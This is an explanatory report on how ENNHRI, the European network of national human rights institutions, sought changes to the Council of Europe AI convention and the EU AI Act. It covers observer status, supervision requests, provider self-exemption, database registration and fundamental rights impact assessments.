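# ENNHRI and European AI law: national human rights institutions on the AI Act and the Council of Europe AI convention

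## What ENNHRI is and what its members can do

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) is a Brussels-based association of 51 public bodies that promote and protect human rights in their own countries. Its members have various names, including ombudsman, commissioner, chancellor of justice and institute. States establish these bodies by law and fund them, and the bodies in turn criticise the states. In recent years ENNHRI has extended this work to the law on artificial intelligence (AI). It commented as an observer while the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, negotiated a treaty on AI. It also sought changes to the European Union's AI Act, and now helps its members with the supervisory work the Act has given them.

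### What makes a body an NHRI

ENNHRI's *Promoting and protecting human rights across wider Europe* defines a national human rights institution (NHRI) as a body that has a mandate from the state, does not answer to the government, and has a remit covering human rights broadly. An ombudsman who deals only with bad administration lacks that broad remit until the law adds a general human rights task, as Czech law did for the Public Defender in July 2025.

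National human rights institutions (NHRIs) are assessed against the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 20 December 1993. The Principles set minimum requirements for an institution's independence, pluralism and effectiveness but leave its form open. An NHRI can be a commission, an ombuds institution, a consultative council or a research institute, according to the *CDDH Report on its examination of the implementation of Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)6* (2026) by the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights. In 23 of the 36 Council of Europe states with an accredited NHRI, one institution is both NHRI and ombudsman.

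Members' powers differ a good deal, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) table *NHRI Accreditation Status and Mandates* (2025) shows. Croatia's Ombudswoman investigates maladministration, visits places of detention under the UN's anti-torture protocol and acts as the country's equality body. The German Institute for Human Rights has none of these roles. It monitors Germany's compliance with the UN disability convention and reports on human trafficking, as well as promoting human rights more generally. ENNHRI represents both institutions when it asks for NHRIs to have a role in overseeing AI.

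### Accreditation

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), not the national government, decides whether an institution meets the Paris Principles. It does this through its Sub-Committee on Accreditation, for which the UN human rights office serves as secretariat (GANHRI, *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process*, 2025).

An institution that fully complies with the Principles gets A status, and one that partially complies gets B status. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*, only A-status institutions can vote or hold office in GANHRI, or take part in the UN Human Rights Council in their own right. B-status institutions can attend GANHRI's meetings.

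The Sub-Committee examines an application, questions the institution by teleconference and drafts a recommendation. The institution then has 28 days to respond. GANHRI's 16-member Bureau takes the final decision within a further 21 days, according to the Asia Pacific Forum. The full process can take far longer than these deadlines suggest. Slovenia's ombudsman took more than two years to reach A status, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Human Rights Ombudsman with the Paris Principles’ highest status*. GANHRI reviews each institution periodically, so the grade is not permanent.

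NHRIs are reviewed by other NHRIs, and ENNHRI observes the process while also coaching its members through it, which could raise doubts about impartiality. But the reviewers do withhold the top grade, sometimes for years. North Macedonia's institution has had B status since 2011 and Slovakia's since 2014.

The Council of Europe's member governments also endorsed the standard in 2021, when their Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)1. It calls on every member state to establish, maintain and strengthen an independent NHRI in line with the Paris Principles, preferably with a basis in the constitution. It also covers cooperation with NHRIs and the conditions they need to work safely. The recommendation is not legally binding. Only about half of the states in a 2023 ENNHRI study had put their NHRI in the constitution, the Council of Europe notes, though the number of states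 with an A-status institution has risen from 28 in 2023 to 29.

The table combines the Council of Europe's count, from a November 2025 workshop, with the count in the EU edition of ENNHRI's *State of the rule of law in Europe* (2026).

| | Member states | With A status | With B status | No accredited institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | 46 | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| European Union | 27 | 20 | 3 | 4 |

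The EU states with B status are Belgium, Hungary and Slovakia. The four without an accredited institution are Czechia, Italy, Malta and Romania. Czechia now has the legislation it needs to apply. Two Romanian institutions have applied, and GANHRI has yet to settle how to treat rival applications from one country. Malta had a bill to create a new human rights and equality commission, but the dissolution of parliament stopped it. Italy has no candidate institution, only proposals that have sat in parliament for years. ENNHRI compiled these figures before it knew the results of the 2026 reviews of the Irish, Dutch, Slovenian and French institutions.

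### Equality bodies, data protection authorities and others

Several other bodies protect rights in Europe, and debates on AI law tend to conflate them. An equality body combats discrimination and supports its victims, which is a narrower remit than an NHRI's. Often one institution does both jobs, as in Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, but Sweden has an Equality Ombudsman and a separate Institute for Human Rights. Equality bodies have their own European network, Equinet, with which ENNHRI has written most of its statements on AI.

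A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data. In that field it is usually much more powerful than an NHRI, because it can order a company to stop using data and can impose fines. It can do little about other problems, such as a policing tool that treats a neighbourhood unfairly without breaking any data protection rule.

FRA, which maintains the table of mandates, is an EU agency in Vienna. It does research and advises the EU's institutions and member states, but does not take up individual complaints. It provides evidence that NHRIs can use and is often a guest at their meetings, but it has no authority over them.

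Politically, the most important distinction is between NHRIs and campaign groups, which are easily confused. Anyone can found a campaign group and choose its causes, whereas an NHRI has a statute, a duty to cover human rights in general and an outside body that checks its independence. It also deals with ministries and parliament as a fellow public institution. The distinction is slightly less clear for ENNHRI itself. Its members are public authorities, but the network is an association, and LobbyFacts' *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions*, which reproduces the EU's register of lobbyists, lists it under non-governmental organisations, platforms and networks. In Brussels, the network therefore has the same formal standing as many advocacy groups.

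### The network

The Portuguese Ombudsman's *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI)* traces ENNHRI to the informal European Group of NHRIs, whose 41 institutions wanted support for their work and a stronger voice in accreditation. ENNHRI became a formal association in November 2013.

ENNHRI now has 51 members, 30 of them from 26 EU states. Italy is the only EU state without a member, while Belgium and Finland each have more than one. The other 21 members come from elsewhere in Europe, including all ten countries that are candidates or potential candidates for EU membership, according to the enlargement edition of ENNHRI's *State of the rule of law in Europe* (2026). Members do not need accreditation. Kosovo's institution, for instance, is an associate member because the country's international status keeps the institution out of the accreditation system.

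The members meet in a General Assembly. ENNHRI's *Annual report 2020* lists a Board, a Finance Committee and a Secretariat below it. On 4 November 2026 the Assembly elected Croatia's Ombudswoman, Tena Šimonović Einwalter, as chair. A year earlier the Assembly had adopted a strategic plan for 2026–2030, as Slovenia's institution reported in *Deputy Ombudsman Dijana Možina Zupanc at the meeting of the European Network* (2025).

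Staff of the national institutions share their knowledge and do much of the specialist work in working groups, including ones on legal questions, the UN disability convention and AI. The AI group's members exchange information on recent rights violations involving AI and try to raise public awareness of the risks. In May 2026 they elected as chair Anete Ilves, who advises Latvia's ombudsman on international law and AI (Office of the Ombudsman of the Republic of Latvia, *Anete Ilves, Advisor to the Ombudsman on international law and artificial intelligence*, 2026). FRA's *ENNHRI AI Working Group meets* describes a session at the group's September 2024 meeting on how to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, with speakers from FRA, Equinet, the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a non-governmental legal centre.

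ENNHRI issues its joint views as statements and "common positions", and its General Assembly can adopt them directly. It did so on 30 March 2026, when it called on governments to protect the independence of the European Court of Human Rights in a planned declaration on migration. Slovenia's ombudsman describes the meeting in *Dr Simona Drenik Bavdek, Human Rights Ombudswoman, is attending the GANHRI Annual Meeting* (2026). Accreditation also matters for voting, as the Slovenian institution gained its vote in ENNHRI along with its A status. For the yearly rule of law reports, each member writes about its own country, following a common method, and the network adds an overview.

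Part of ENNHRI's money comes from the EU, whose Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme funds a "regranting" scheme through which the network passes money on to its members in EU states. The scheme has nine new projects in 2026. DevelopmentAid's directory page *ENNHRI* lists the European Commission and the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, among the network's funders. ENNHRI has also asked the Commission to provide for NHRIs in the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034.

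ENNHRI has criticised the European Commission fairly openly on AI, although its position gives it a reason to be polite. ENNHRI and Equinet opposed the Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen parts of the EU's digital law. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) passed on to its own government their message that member states must reject any broad dismantling of rights protections in digital policy and AI.

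### Two laws on AI

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, adopted on 17 May 2024, is a treaty that binds only those that ratify it. States must ensure that the use of AI within the treaty's scope respects human rights, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so. For ENNHRI's members outside the EU, the convention is more important than the AI Act because EU rules are not part of their national law.

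The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states without having to be turned into national law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on the companies and public bodies that make or use it. The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

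A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is normally a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The software company that develops the program and puts it on the market is the provider. Its duties include managing risks, checking the data for bias and writing the technical documentation. A supermarket chain that uses the program to draw up shortlists is the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses such a system. The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces these duties. It can demand the documentation and, if the program breaks the rules, have it corrected or taken off the market.

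Suppose the program marks down women over fifty. A rejected applicant may know that software played a part, but she cannot see how it ranked her against other applicants. She can complain to the equality body about discrimination, or to the data protection authority about the handling of her CV. The NHRI, depending on its powers, might take up her case or tell parliament that the law is failing people like her. But the software company and the supermarket hold the evidence, and the market surveillance authority, which has the clearest right to demand it, may never have handled a discrimination case.

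### The argument behind ENNHRI's work on AI

ENNHRI has proposed much the same answer to that problem for both laws. It argues that states already have independent human rights bodies, so they should link the new AI supervisors to them and give those bodies the access and resources they need. In their comments on the draft treaty, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) reminded the negotiators that states themselves had created NHRIs and equality bodies as part of their public institutions. Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023) applied the same reasoning to the EU's planned AI Office, the supervisor for the most powerful AI models. The two networks argued that the office lacked experience in enforcing equality and fundamental rights, which their members had gained from years of complaints and court cases. They added that victims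 of AI often cannot tell that they are victims, which is a reason to let a public body act without waiting for one to come forward.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended in 2024 that states appoint those authorities as market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, border control and the courts. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reports that the Board also wanted states to consider them for most other sensitive uses. This is compatible with ENNHRI's proposal, since a data protection authority can cooperate with an NHRI just as well as any other regulator can. But the two bodies see the problem differently. The Board's case is strongest where the harm comes from the misuse of personal data, and ENNHRI's is strongest where it comes from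 discrimination, an unfair trial or a benefit wrongly refused.

ENNHRI is asking for a bigger role for its members, but the members themselves are less keen on new roles, at least on the terms governments usually offer. Institutions in 12 EU states told ENNHRI that they lacked the resources for their existing mandates, and most wanted governments to consult them before assigning more. Greece's institution said technical mandates call for specialised staff and further training. In Finland, where the Parliamentary Ombudsman took on a role under the AI Act in 2025, the NHRI's budget was reduced as part of general public spending cuts.

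## Commenting on a treaty as an observer: the Council of Europe AI convention

While governments were negotiating the AI convention at the Council of Europe, ENNHRI argued there for linking AI supervisors to existing human rights bodies. It could attend and comment but not vote, and it had no seat in the drafting group. Its main contribution was a 2023 joint statement with Equinet on who should check that states keep their promises.

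### From a feasibility study to a treaty

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) for two years. According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI was to examine whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what it might contain. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* reports that CAHAI's feasibility study gave governments the choice of updating existing treaties, for instance by adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, or writing a new one.

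In 2021 CAHAI invited institutions, but not individuals, to fill in a questionnaire on what a legal framework on AI should cover. According to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, the answers fed into a report for the group preparing the elements of the framework, but the group did not have to use it. What ENNHRI contributed in these years is unclear. It later used the paper CAHAI adopted in December 2021 outlining possible elements of a treaty.

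The Committee of Ministers then gave the drafting to a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which first met in April 2022. The ministers wanted a framework convention, which sets general principles and leaves much of the detail to each state, and they wanted it to be "conducive to innovation". Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the talks. CAI finished the text in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

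### A seat in the plenary but not in the drafting group

CAI's terms of reference listed ENNHRI as an observer, which meant it could send representatives to meetings but not vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Equinet had to apply for the same status, and CAI admitted it in January 2023.

By then attending the plenary had become less useful, because in September 2022 CAI had moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to potential parties to the treaty. This excluded ENNHRI and every other non-state observer. The United States was also formally an observer, but it could take part in the drafting because it could one day sign the treaty. FRA had a better position than ENNHRI because its staff took part in the negotiations as members of the EU's delegation.

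Several observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the chair to protest and asked to join the drafting group, or at least to watch it. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) does not list ENNHRI among those who wrote. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept its decision.

The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, argued that observers would still be involved throughout the work. Each drafting session would fall between two plenaries. Observers could propose wording before the session, and within days after it they would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes. This was a real concession because it let ENNHRI respond to actual text. But ENNHRI could not hear which government had objected to a proposal or why, which made objections hard to answer.

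That may have been the purpose. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv also reported that CAI never formally made the decision and that the secretariat simply put it in the minutes. The official record contradicts this, and in any case the committee confirmed the arrangement in January 2023.

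ENNHRI could also make its views known through the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, whose office could send representatives to CAI. At the end of March 2023 the Commissioner met the heads of NHRIs and equality bodies in Amsterdam. Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe* describes a session there, co-moderated by ENNHRI's Secretary-General, Debbie Kohner, on the problems these bodies face with AI and the new roles they might take on.

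### What ENNHRI and Equinet asked for

In April 2023, CAI's plenary negotiated Chapter VII of the draft, which dealt with supervision both within each country and in Strasbourg. The *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* asked for changes at both levels, mostly modelled on texts that governments had already negotiated. The main model was Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. The statement also drew on CAHAI's elements paper and the EU's draft AI Act.

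The networks wanted national supervisors to have at least the power to investigate and intervene, handle individual complaints, issue decisions and, where appropriate, impose administrative sanctions. They argued that without these powers a supervisor could not secure the accountability or redress that the draft treaty promised. Convention 108+ already gave similar powers to data protection authorities. EU governments had also included a complaints mechanism in their common position on the AI Act, so it would have been hard for them to argue that one was unworkable in the Council of Europe treaty.

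Supervisors would also need access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality. Source code alone often reveals little about a system that has learned its behaviour from data, so the words "all necessary information" may matter more. The networks asked for this point to go into the explanatory report, the commentary that accompanies a Council of Europe treaty, rather than the treaty. That made the point easier for states to accept but gave it less legal weight.

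ENNHRI and Equinet welcomed the draft's requirement of independence, but they wanted the explanatory report to specify what independence meant. As guidance, they pointed to Convention 108+, the 2021 recommendation on NHRIs and the Council of Europe's standards for equality bodies.

The networks asked for a duty to inform and consult existing rights bodies, the request that most directly concerned their own members. The new supervisors would work alongside NHRIs and equality bodies, and the networks feared duplicated work and contradictory findings. Under their proposal, an AI supervisor that found that a hiring program marked down older women would have to tell the equality body. The networks also wanted states to consult civil society, experts and affected people before choosing a supervisor.

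In Strasbourg, the networks asked for a "Committee" of the Parties instead of a "Conference". CAHAI had recommended a committee, and other Council of Europe treaties usually have one. The networks argued that AI was too complex and changed too quickly for a body without a broad mandate and suitable members. States could send people from their national supervisors, as under Convention 108+. A standing subgroup of NHRIs, equality bodies, researchers, developers and organisations representing people subject to AI systems would advise the committee, which would monitor and report on states' compliance.

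### What the states agreed

The table compares these requests with the adopted treaty and with the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, after the second of three readings.

| Request | December 2023 draft | Adopted convention |
|---|---|---|
| Independent national supervisors | Independent and impartial "mechanisms" (Article 26) | Same wording |
| Powers to investigate, decide and impose sanctions | "Necessary powers", with no list | Same wording |
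| Complaints to the supervisor | Included, but in brackets because states had not agreed (Article 14) | Complaints to "competent authorities" (Article 14) |
| Access to information, including source code | Information for bodies with legal authority to see it; no mention of source code | Much the same |
| Duty to inform and consult existing rights bodies | Measures to promote cooperation, "where practicable" | Same wording |
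| Committee of the Parties | Conference of the Parties (Article 24) | Conference of the Parties (Article 23) |
| Standing stakeholder subgroup | Cooperation with stakeholders, with public hearings where appropriate | Much the same |
| Power to monitor and report on compliance | No power to monitor; no reporting duty | States report on themselves (Article 24) |

The treaty contains the word on independence that ENNHRI and Equinet wanted, but its explanatory report weakens it. In the report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters describe independence as "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in government and parliament, and accept that a supervisor may sit inside a government body that assesses or supervises AI. An NHRI organised like that would struggle to get A status. The two networks had hoped the report would make the standard stricter. The report is not an authoritative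 interpretation, though, so the parties could still agree on a stricter reading.

ENNHRI's members did better on cooperation. Article 26 requires a state that sets up a supervisor separate from its existing human rights structures to promote effective cooperation between them, and the drafters name NHRIs and equality bodies in their commentary. But this duty applies only "where practicable", which gives governments a way to avoid it, and the supervisor has no duty to inform or consult anyone. It is hard to judge how much credit ENNHRI deserves for the clause, because the states agreed on the wording in private.

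The change on complaints may matter more than it seems. The bracketed text of December 2023 would have let people complain to the AI supervisor. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted lets a state send complaints to a court, an ombudsman or any other competent authority. Some complaints may therefore go to an NHRI that has received no extra staff to handle them, while the AI supervisor is never told about the problem.

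Reporting is the clearest improvement on the December draft. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and to address risks from private companies. The Conference can identify problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. It has no explicit power to investigate a state or check a report against outside evidence, and no fixed meeting schedule.

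The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and these will set the format of the reports. UN human rights committees regularly take evidence from NHRIs when they examine a government's report. ENNHRI could ask the Conference to do the same, but the Conference adopts its rules by consensus, so one government could block the request.

### The case for flexible wording

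The negotiating states had serious reasons for avoiding a detailed model. They pointed to the differences between their legal systems and the very wide range of uses of AI. They also argued that every party already had regulators and other ways to protect rights, so it should be free to extend the work of those bodies instead of creating new ones. Many articles therefore require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, which lets a government keep its existing law if that law already meets the requirement.

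Because the treaty is open to countries outside Europe, its drafters also could not assume that every party would have the institutions common in Europe. The United States has no national data protection authority, and neither it nor Japan has an accredited NHRI. Convention 108+ is also open to countries outside Europe and does list the powers of supervisors, but the United States has not joined it. The negotiating states had to choose between a more exact treaty and one the United States might sign, and they mostly chose the second.

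In June 2023 a Euractiv article, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, reported that countries disagreed over how strong the follow-up mechanism should be and whether outside experts should take part. Some also wanted discretion to restrict access to remedies.

### Private companies and national security

The most public dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, the United States tried to exclude them, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Under the resulting compromise, states must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", and each state declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations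 or by taking "other appropriate measures".

PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, called this different treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova links the treatment of public and private users to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

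The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. ECNL, a non-profit law centre that represented international NGOs in the talks, criticised this exemption in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) and compared the treaty to an empty eggshell.

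ENNHRI and Equinet's joint statement dealt only with supervision and took no position on either question. But the convention's scope limits what a supervisor can do, because Article 26 covers only the obligations in the convention. If a government chooses "other appropriate measures" for companies, even a well-funded and independent supervisor may have little to enforce against a supermarket that uses a biased hiring program. ENNHRI's requests on supervision would have achieved much less in such a country, even if the states had accepted them all.

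### HUDERIA

CAI also produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, presented a draft in January 2023, and CAI adopted the methodology in November 2024.

The work starts with an analysis of context. An authority that wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims, for example, would look at what the system is for, where it would operate and whose rights it could affect. It would then involve the people concerned, such as claimants and caseworkers. Next, it would assess the risks and impacts, including how serious and likely they are, and draw up a mitigation plan to prevent or reduce the harm. It would repeat the exercise as the system or its surroundings change, until it takes the system out of use.

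CAI deliberately kept the HUDERIA method separate from the treaty. The convention obliges states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks. HUDERIA is guidance on how they might do this, supplemented by a more detailed model with practical tools. States can use another method, and an authority is not legally required to use HUDERIA unless its own country has made it compulsory. By contrast, the EU's AI Act directly obliges certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

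ENNHRI and Equinet did not discuss HUDERIA in their 2023 statement, and ENNHRI seems to have been more interested in the FRIA. Work on the two overlapped in April 2025, when CAI's chair, Mario Hernández Ramos, took part in an ENNHRI webinar on how to carry out a good FRIA (Council of Europe, *CAI Chair participates in ENNHRI webinar on Fundamental Rights and Impact Assessments*, 2025).

### Ratification and a new committee

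Ten signatories signed the convention on the first day, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

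The European Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The European Parliament gave its consent, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. This counts towards the five ratifications needed for the treaty to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 states, so those three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU. At a meeting in April 2026, officials were still urging governments to ratify so that the treaty could enter into force early. Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were working on ratification, and North Macedonia was preparing to sign.

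The treaty may change little for ENNHRI's members inside the EU. Under the proposed decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would implement the convention exclusively through its own law, chiefly the AI Act. Weakening the Act would therefore weaken the EU's means of meeting its treaty obligations. Outside the EU, in countries such as Moldova or Georgia, ratification could give an NHRI a supervisory body to work with and a government report to challenge.

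CAI's mandate ended in 2025. Its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), promotes the convention and is developing HUDERIA further, with guidance on involving affected people, dividing responsibilities and buying AI systems. The Council of Europe's *1st Meeting, Draft Meeting Report* (2026) lists ENNHRI and Equinet among the 34 organisations that CDNET admitted as observers in April 2026. CDNET handled them under the agenda item for civil society organisations. Admission depends on the goodwill of governments, and an objection from Türkiye was enough to hold up the application of the International Network Against Cyber Hate.

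## Seeking changes to a law: the EU AI Act from 2021 to 2026

ENNHRI had no observer's seat for the AI Act. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. Outside organisations have to persuade people in those institutions or in national capitals. ENNHRI tried to do this twice, while the EU was writing the Act and later when the Commission proposed to loosen it.

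### The first round

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The two then negotiated a common text with the Commission in closed talks, known as the "trilogue", and reached a deal on 9 December 2023.

In a 2023 Common Position, ENNHRI welcomed the Act as "an ambitious piece of legislation" and asked for changes. It wanted every system on the Act's list of sensitive uses to count as high-risk, and fundamental rights assessments for all AI systems. It also asked for wider registration in the EU's database and a right to complain even when no victim had been identified. It called for bans on certain biometric and predictive practices, and for the Act to cover AI in the EU's migration databases.

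By then the Council had fixed its position, and campaign groups had been lobbying for much longer. Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reproduces the demands that 114 of these groups made in November 2021.

In late 2023, during the trilogue, Equinet and ENNHRI sent the negotiators a joint statement with seven requests, several of which repeated the Common Position. The networks also wanted independent testing of all foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots), not only the most powerful. They asked that the testers include people with expertise in equality and fundamental rights.

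The table compares the main requests in the two documents with the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

| Request | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Every listed use is high-risk | Providers can exempt systems that pose no significant risk (Article 6(3)) |
| Impact assessments by public and private deployers | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers (Article 27) |
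| Input from NHRIs and equality bodies into those assessments | No duty to seek it |
| Wider registration | Public authorities must register their use of most listed systems; entries on policing and migration are not public (Article 49) |
| Complaints without an identified victim | Any person or organisation can complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) |
| Bans on biometric surveillance, categorisation and emotion recognition | Partial bans, with exceptions for some police uses (Article 5) |
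| A separate ban on predictive policing | Ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality (Article 5) |
| Coverage of EU migration databases | AI components in use before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply (Article 111) |
| Independent testing of all foundation models | Extra duties only for models with "systemic risk"; no compulsory outside testing (Article 55) |

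The networks had their greatest success on complaints. Under Article 85, an equality body can report a biased hiring program without first finding a rejected applicant, although the Act does not entitle it to a decision. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights*, from July 2023, also asked for complaints that do not depend on a particular victim.

The result on predictive policing was much weaker. The networks had argued that biases built into these tools lead to excessive policing of certain groups, and that a human check would not prevent this because people tend to trust a computer's output. The Act's ban does not apply if an officer uses the system to support an assessment already based on facts about a crime. It also does not cover predictions about places, so software that sends patrols to particular streets remains legal.

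### When a provider exempts its own system

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system listed in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament and the Council each added an exception for systems that posed little risk. They had a reasonable case, since the annex covers whole fields such as recruitment. Without an exception, a program that puts CVs into a common format would carry the same duties as one that ranks applicants.

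Equinet and ENNHRI objected that the exception left the judgement to developers, who often knew little about fundamental rights and had a reason to play down the risks. The networks also cited a critical opinion from Parliament's legal service. Campaign groups made much the same objection in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. But Parliament and the Council had both put some form of exception into their negotiating positions, so the networks were asking them to drop something on which they largely agreed.

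The exception survived. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. It must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already done;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

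A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider applies these tests itself and must document its reasoning, but does not need anyone's approval. As a safeguard, Article 49(2) requires the provider to register the system in an EU database.

Suppose the software company from the earlier example also sells a program that checks whether job applications are complete. The company considers this a narrow procedural task. But the program rejects anyone with an unexplained gap in their employment history, including many women who took time off to raise children. Because the company has exempted the program, the Act does not require the company to test it for bias or the supermarket to tell applicants about it.

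A rejected applicant will probably never look in the database, but an equality body can look there and find the company's name, the program's stated purpose and the condition the company relied on. The market surveillance authority could then demand the company's written reasoning. Without the entry, the authority might not know that this reasoning existed.

Private companies that use a system do not have to register, so the equality body would still need to find out which program the supermarket had bought. Police, migration and border systems are registered in a non-public section, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*.

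In November 2025 the Commission proposed to cut costs by deleting the registration duty for exempted systems. ENNHRI and Equinet opposed this in a joint statement on 12 March 2026. They argued that the paperwork was fairly light, so removing the duty would save providers very little. They also pointed out that EU law already has stricter registration rules for medical devices and electrical equipment.

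The Dutch NHRI, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the statement to the Dutch Senate to supplement its own submission, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), for a meeting with two ministers about the Dutch negotiating position.

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps registration, which it calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entry. The original list, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and the member states where it was available. The amended list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. An equality body in Portugal can therefore no longer tell from the database whether a system is available there or why its provider considered it not high-risk.

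Other organisations besides ENNHRI helped save the duty. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine digital and human rights organisations, describes a long campaign by civil society and its partners against the deletion. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, still considered the shorter entry a step backwards.

How often providers use the exemption will depend partly on the Commission's guidance. The Act required guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months late.

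### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

The Commission's proposal did not include the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Parliament added it in 2023, as *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024) explains. Equinet and ENNHRI supported Parliament's version because an AI system's effect depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A provider testing a system in its office cannot foresee every use.

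According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services. It also applies to deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

A public hospital that uses a high-risk program to recruit nurses must therefore carry out a FRIA, but a supermarket that uses the same program to recruit cashiers does not have to, even though the program may treat women over fifty just as badly in both places.

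The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system. It must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. The assessment must set out how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For the hospital, this might mean checking whether the program scores older applicants lower and naming someone who can overrule it.

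The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* notes. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, but it must update any information that is out of date.

This falls well short of the assessments for all systems that ENNHRI wanted. Negotiators had considered limiting the duty to the public sector, so including banks and insurers was a gain. But the duty does not cover most private employers, and the networks had warned that the private sector is a major source of discrimination by AI. They had also rejected leaving companies to the EU's planned law on corporate due diligence, which would have required less information.

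Deployers also do not have to consult anyone. The networks had wanted to keep Parliament's requirement that deployers seek input from NHRIs, equality bodies and civil society. It could have overwhelmed small institutions, many of which already lack staff, with requests from across the public sector. But it would also have given them early notice of systems they may now discover only after someone complains.

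Public authorities must put a summary of the findings of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the EU database, but not the full assessment. A private bank does not have to publish anything.

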